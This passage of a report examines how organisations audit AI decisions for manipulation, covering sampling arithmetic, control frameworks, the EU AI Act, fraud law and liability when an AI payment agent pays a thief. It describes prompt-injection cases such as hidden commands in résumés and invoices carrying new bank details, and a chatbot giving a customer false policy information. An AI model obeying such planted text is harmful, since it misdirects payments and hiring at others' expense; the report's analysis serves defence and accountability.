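The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *r*) is negative. At a rate of 1%, close to the share of hireEZ résumés with hidden text, this gives 2.9957 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor has to check 299 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 50 hours.

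This assumes that the auditor recognises every manipulated case. If she catches only a share *c* of them, *r* × *c* replaces *r* in the formula.

| Manipulated share | Cases needed if she catches all | Cases needed if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

If *c* is zero, as it may be for good forgeries when the auditor has only the claim file, no sample is large enough.

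If an auditor checks a sample of 299 decisions and finds none manipulated, the manipulation rate is probably below 1%, but 10,000 decisions could still include dozens of manipulated ones. Finding one manipulated decision doesn't establish the rate either. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 decisions.

In risk-based sampling, auditors spend more of their time on the cases most likely to have problems. For example, the company with 10,000 cases a month, 100 of them manipulated, might use software that flags 545 cases, including 50 of the manipulated ones. About 9% of the flagged cases are manipulated, so an auditor who checks 32 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one manipulated case. Sampling from all 10,000 cases would take roughly ten times as many checks for the same chance.

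The 9,455 unflagged cases contain the remaining 50 manipulated ones, a rate of about 0.5%. An auditor would have to check 565 of them to have the same probability of finding at least one, compared with 299 in a plain random sample. Checking only the flagged cases finds manipulation quickly but reveals nothing about the kinds that the software misses.

She also can't simply add the two groups together. Suppose she checks 100 flagged cases and finds nine manipulated, then checks 300 others and finds two. Eleven out of 400 suggests a rate of 2.75%, or 275 cases a month. Weighting each group by its real size gives

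$$545 \times \frac{9}{100} + 9{,}455 \times \frac{2}{300} \approx 112,$$

which is much closer to the true 100. More than half of that estimate rests on just two cases, so it could easily be well off.

Auditors often treat large amounts as risky too. That makes sense for finding honest errors, but an attacker who knows about the $15,000 limit will send invoices for $14,200. A sample for finding manipulation should include plenty of cases just below the organisation's limits.

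### What the professional frameworks ask for

No single standard covers every part of auditing AI decisions. COSO's February 2026 guidance comes closest, because it applies a framework that auditors already use. It explains what each of the 17 principles in that 2013 framework means for generative AI. According to KPMG (2026), the framework went through a formal process and is authoritative, while the guidance only helps companies apply it.

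The most useful idea for an auditor in COSO's guidance is reliance, which means using AI output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. A company relies on the model if a clerk approves a payment after seeing only the model's result that three documents match. It isn't relying on the model if she repeats the comparison herself, on every invoice or a sample, and documents it. COSO expects a company that relies on AI to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support all this.

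COSO also wants companies to include synthetic records and crafted prompts in their fraud risk assessments, to have different people configure the AI and review its output, and to run simulated attacks. It treats susceptibility to prompt injection as a deficiency that a company should report and fix even if nobody has exploited it. It suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, which can catch random errors, but one manipulation may fool all the models, as the laundered papers did.

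The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance, much of it unfinished. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online tracker, lists the original framework as still current in May 2026 but under revision. NIST published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. KPMG describes its three areas as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Farmer and Abutouq, analysing the draft for a law firm, note that it stresses human oversight of actions taken through AI and checks on where data came from. More detailed lists of controls for AI systems were still in development.

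ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. The tracker *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls it the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has the required management system, with policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. The certificate doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether a sentence hidden in an input changes a particular AI screener's ratings.

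Banks have the longest experience of auditing models, but their main US guidance now excludes generative and agentic AI. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes these systems because they are too new and fast-changing. For the models it does cover, the guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. Internal auditors judge whether the bank does this work properly, without repeating it themselves. None of the guidance is enforceable.

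In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information about banks' use of such AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Examiners began to fill the gap that autumn. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. The OCC (2026) issued a framework for federal examiners after an October executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The framework covers generative and agentic systems and groups testing, auditability, vendors and internal audit under assurance, meaning evidence that controls still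 work. It ranks risk by consequences instead of sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is consistent with the formula for the largest loss, which also leaves out the model's quality.

Evidence that organisations follow any of this is thin. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* describes NIST's framework as widely adopted, including by US federal agencies. In the Deloitte article *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner argue that organisations that act early on COSO's guidance can expand their use of generative AI with more confidence, especially in financial reporting. But an organisation could formally adopt either framework without keeping a copy of the text its model received.

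## What does the law require, and who pays for a manipulated decision?

Unlike COSO's and NIST's guidance, the law is binding. Some laws govern how an organisation builds and runs its workflow. Others determine whether the person who submitted the document did anything wrong and who bears any financial loss. Most of these laws are older than LLMs, and the main exception, the EU's AI Act of 2024, has not fully taken effect.

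### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists many of them, including filtering job applications, assessing whether people are creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It doesn't list handling motor insurance claims, moderating social media posts or approving invoices, so the valve company's invoice workflow falls outside these rules regardless of how much it pays out.

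An employer can't remove a hiring tool from the list just by having a recruiter approve its choices. According to *Employment Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already done.

The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

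Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that installs a résumé screener in November 2027 and leaves its design alone may therefore never have to comply. It is unclear whether switching to a newer model would count as a significant change. Roy and colleagues' audit suggests that it should, because the same score meant different things when it came from different models.

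*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit system weaknesses and alter the outputs. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a résumé fits this description fairly well, because an applicant may upload a file but has no authority to set the rating. A forged certificate fits badly, because the model reads it correctly and the forger exploits no technical weakness. A truthful application polished by an LLM seems to fall outside the article altogether.

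Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security and gives no figure, so nobody can yet say whether a screener that resists 99% of hidden instructions complies. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs become later inputs. A planted note in a customer's file causes harm in much the same way, but saving a note doesn't change the model, so a developer could argue that its system isn't learning.

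*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override the output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough, since some participants in the hiring experiment followed advice they themselves called poor. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

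These articles set requirements for the system, which mainly concern its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. *Article 26* covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An employer has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them;
- suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights;
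- make sure that input data is relevant, but only as far as it controls that data, which excludes most of what an applicant writes.

A recruiter who has one minute to review each application arguably lacks the necessary support. No court has ruled on how much time is enough, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

The rules on records leave the most room for a manipulated decision to go unexplained. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where logs must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it. A résumé screener's log might satisfy the wording by recording times, scores and model versions but not the text extracted from each résumé, which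 an auditor would need to find a hidden sentence.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI decide together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. This is a scholarly reading of Article 12, not a ruling. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. If an applicant is rejected in April and complains in December, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

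### Rights to contest a decision and to know the reasons

European data-protection law already covers some of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a specific law permits, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

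Article 22 may still apply to a decision that a person signs only as a formality. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a company that sells résumé ratings could be making the decision if recruiters almost always accept its ratings.

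These rights are most useful to someone whose own file the model misjudged, and much less useful to the honest applicants who lost interviews to ten cheats, because the model may have assessed their résumés correctly. An applicant who contested her own rating wouldn't learn that someone else's résumé contained a hidden command, and the employer would have good reason not to show her a rival's file. A fine under the AI Act wouldn't compensate her either. Fines imposed by the EU's AI Office go into the EU budget.

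In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the act, and its official commentary require the lender to give the specific principal reasons, not just cite a low score. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

A lender that copies an LLM's explanation into the rejection letter could break this rule without knowing it, because the explanation may not match what produced the decision. Complying is easier if the model only extracts fields such as income and debts and ordinary code applies the lending criteria, because the code can record which criterion the applicant failed. But the law helps only with wrongful rejections, since someone who gets a loan by manipulating the model receives no rejection letter and has no reason to complain.

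### Can anyone lie to a machine?

In law, deception traditionally required a victim with a mind. *Davies v Flackett*, an English case from 1973, became associated with the view that nobody can deceive a machine, because a machine has no mind. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison and Another* (2004), a man fighting extradition to Germany argued that his alleged misuse of other people's passwords had deceived only a machine, and so might not be an offence in England. The judges held that the 1973 case had not settled whether a machine can be deceived, and they did not have to decide the question themselves because the scheme had also deceived people.

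Parliament made clear in section 2(5) of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* that a person can make a false representation by submitting it to any system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human involvement. The explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

A prosecutor still has to prove the person acted dishonestly, knew the representation was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended to make a gain or cause a loss. The offence doesn't require anyone to believe the statement or any money to change hands. A claimant who sends an insurer a doctored photo can therefore commit the full offence even if the insurer's software rejects it immediately.

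English courts have reached a similar position in civil law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a case about car orders placed using false claims to a Renault discount. An assistant typed the orders into Renault UK's computer, which ordered the cars from France. The judge called her "the last human brain in contact with the claim", and held that a person can be liable for deceit when the false statement is made to a machine.

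Germany defined a separate offence that does not depend on whether a computer can be deceived. Section 263a of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who, seeking an unlawful material benefit, damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing. The means include incorrect data and "other unauthorised influence". The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

The table applies section 2 of the Fraud Act to submissions like those in earlier examples.

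| Submission | Is there a false statement? | Is it fraud under section 2? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made photo of a cracked bumper with a false repair invoice | Yes | Yes, if the claimant knew |
| Hidden claim that the employer has relaxed the requirements | Yes | Probably |
| Hidden command to rank the applicant first, with every fact true | Only by implication, if at all | Arguable |
| True, visible application polished with AI | Usually not | Usually not |

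The hidden command is the hardest case because a command doesn't assert anything. A prosecutor could argue that submitting a résumé implies that the visible page is the whole application. In a similar example from the Fraud Act's explanatory notes, someone who pays with a card they have no right to use falsely implies that they are authorised to use it, even if they say nothing. The defence could reply that submitting a PDF implies no such thing, since many legitimate files contain text that doesn't show on the page, such as image descriptions. No court appears to have decided the point.

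The German offence may fit a hidden command better because it doesn't require a statement, but it does require damage to property. A command that diverts a payment causes such damage, but one that wins an interview probably doesn't. The judges in *Holmes* also mentioned a possible charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. That charge would fit a command hidden in a résumé less well, because Holmes had allegedly used other people's passwords, whereas an employer invites applicants to upload files.

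The Fraud Act covers only gains and losses of money or other property. A salary counts, so a lie in a job application can be fraud, but a good review of an academic paper doesn't count by itself.

Similar cases can also differ in whether the person was dishonest. An employee who recreates a lost receipt for a real $30 taxi ride makes a false statement about who issued it, but a jury might not consider that dishonest. The explanatory notes describe an old test under which defendants also had to realise that ordinary people would see their conduct as dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2017, so an applicant can't avoid a finding of dishonesty just because she thinks hiding keywords is fair.

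An employer that wants to know whether applicants used AI to polish their applications can ask them. An applicant who uses an LLM to describe her real experience isn't making a false statement, but she makes one if she then ticks a box saying she wrote the application without AI.

### What a conference can forbid

An organisation can prohibit conduct that criminal law may not cover. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by ICML, the machine-learning conference, that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review from an LLM is scientific misconduct. ICML had banned its reviewers from using LLMs to write reviews that year, so an author might have argued that the prompt could not affect any reviewer who followed the rules. ICML compared hiding a prompt to trying to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept the bribe.

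The statement made an exception for prompts meant to detect whether reviewers are using LLMs, a technique ICML itself used in 2026. Organisers use these prompts to check whether reviewers are keeping to the conference's rules, whereas an author's prompt is meant to change a decision that belongs to the conference.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection. Unlike fraud under section 2 of the Fraud Act, a breach doesn't require a false statement or an intention to gain money. The conference may reject every paper by an author who breaks the rule, even if some co-authors knew nothing about the breach, and may give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask. The rule can therefore punish co-authors who did nothing wrong and may have had no practical way of finding white text that someone else added just before the deadline.

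The rule defines prompt injection as inserting specially crafted text to manipulate LLMs. It doesn't require the text to be hidden or to contain an instruction, so read literally, it might cover a visible paragraph that an author reworded to appeal to an AI reviewer, which comes close to paper laundering. An employer that copies the rule into its application terms should say whether it means hidden text, instructions, or any wording chosen with a model in mind. Otherwise, honest applicants won't know whether they may use an AI writing tool.

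### Who bears the loss when an agent pays a thief?

The thief owes the money back, but the victim often can't find them. If the real valve supplier bills for 40 valves and delivers 28, the company at least knows whom to sue. If a stranger posing as the supplier diverts the $14,200, the company will generally still owe the real supplier for the valves, so it may have to pay $28,400 in total.

RUSI, a UK defence and security think tank, analyses a similar case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2 December 2026). A very small business has an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent pays into that account. The owner neither personally approved the payment nor clicked on a malicious link. UK law offers two routes to a refund, but it is unclear whether either covers this payment.

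The first is for unauthorised payments, which the bank normally has to refund promptly. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance, without approving each transaction. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented by letting the agent pay invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices doesn't cover following a thief's instructions inside one. RUSI points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than discretion to choose recipients. It adds that the rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent.

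A written limit of that kind should help the owner, but the bank may never see it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a Fortune article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, explains that a customer may have given an agent access to an account weeks before a disputed purchase. Even if the current task forbids buying, the agent can still present a valid access token, and the shop sees only that token because the restriction stays with the AI provider.

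The second route is a scheme that has required payment firms since October 2024 to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone tricks the victim into sending the money. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so this owner would qualify but a larger manufacturer would not. However, the rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and RUSI notes that they leave unclear what happens when the target is software.

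Section 2(5) solved a similar problem for criminal fraud, but the reimbursement rules have no equivalent provision. A fraudster can therefore be guilty of lying to the agent while the victim has no clear right to a refund. If both routes fail and the invoice was for £900, the owner loses £900 and may still owe the real supplier another £900.

The outcome of a claim may depend on whether the AI made the payment or only recommended it. RUSI describes how fraudsters copied the website of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley after it closed, and ChatGPT then included some of the copies in its shopping answers. A customer who found a fake shop this way and paid by bank transfer would have an easier claim than if the AI had made the payment, because the fraudsters had deceived a person.

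The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could treat agents by analogy with APP fraud, where the bank or other firm that sends the payment must usually reimburse the consumer. That would protect customers who cannot inspect hidden text. But it would also make banks pay for the failures of agents they did not choose or build, and customers who expect a refund have less reason to limit what an agent can do.

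Banks have an obvious interest in avoiding that outcome. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks cautioned in September that shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details and weaken payment security. RUSI adds that in October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned of "rogue agents" and told customers to be aware of what a "liability transfer" could mean for them. The banks' security concern is still reasonable, because Pinsent Masons notes that the UK's rules on proving a customer's identity were written on the assumption that a person starts the payment, and in the Cornell Tech and Yale experiments an agent could read the emailed code meant to prove a person's approval.

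### What payment records can prove

When a customer disputes a transaction, records from Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each participant had. For the £900 invoice, they might show that the agent had valid access and which account details it received. They would not show whether the owner's consent covered the payment, as in Luitel's example of the agent that bought a shirt without permission.

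He argues that accountability needs five things:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task;
- limits specific to that task;
- a link across every company's records of the transaction;
- a check before each action;
- records that reveal any later alteration.

The limits and the check before each action could also prevent the loss. If the owner had approved payments only to verified accounts, and the payment service had checked each payment against that limit, the £900 would not have gone to the thief. In most other cases, better records would only make it easier to decide who is to blame.

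In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects different companies' systems.

### The AI supplier and the company's own chatbot

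The company that supplied the model or agent is often the hardest to make pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that losses in the UK tend to fall on users and payment firms, while AI developers often sit outside strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the usual remedies for a faulty service are to repeat it or reduce its price, neither of which recovers stolen money. Emerging EU reforms still don't compensate pure economic loss, such as a stolen payment, where money is lost without injury or damage to property.

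A business can try to negotiate better terms. The law firm Ashfords warns in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that an AI provider, a wallet company, a bank and a merchant may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary. The customer can then be left with a chain of contracts in which each company holds another responsible. Ashfords recommends contracts that match the payment's actual path. A small business that accepts standard terms online is unlikely to get such contracts, but a large buyer could insist that the supplier pay if the agent exceeds a stated limit.

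A company has a harder time blaming the AI when its own chatbot misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

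The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and nobody had manipulated the chatbot. But if a stranger plants text in a bank's records, as Blue41's tester did at bunq, and the bank's assistant then shows a customer a fake login request, the ruling supports the customer's claim for any money lost as a result. The bank could reply that it took reasonable care, and the customer could answer that its filters checked each payment description separately. A customer who tricks a chatbot into promising him a discount has a much weaker case. Moffatt reasonably relied on what the airline's chatbot told him, while this customer would be relying on a promise he had in effect written himself.
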